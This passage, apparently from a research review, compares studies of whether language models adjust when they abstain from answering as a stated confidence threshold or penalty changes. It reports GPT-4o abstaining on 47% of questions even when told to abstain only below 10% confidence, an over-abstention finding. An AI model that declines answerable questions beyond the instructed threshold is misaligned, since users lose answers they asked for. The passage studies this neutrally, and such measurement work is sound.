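Some models do change their cut-off, however. Moon reports that the large models in Kumaran, Daw and colleagues' study abstained more as the instructed confidence threshold rose, though GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when told to do so only below 10% confidence. Four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues also abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than if they had always abstained. Both studies' prompts stated the threshold as a probability, whereas RiskEval gave only the penalty, so the model had to work out the threshold. That may explain part of the difference, but Moon's small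 models also saw the threshold and didn't follow it, so capability probably matters as well. Steering a model's confidence up and down at several stated penalties would show how much its cut-off changes with the penalty.
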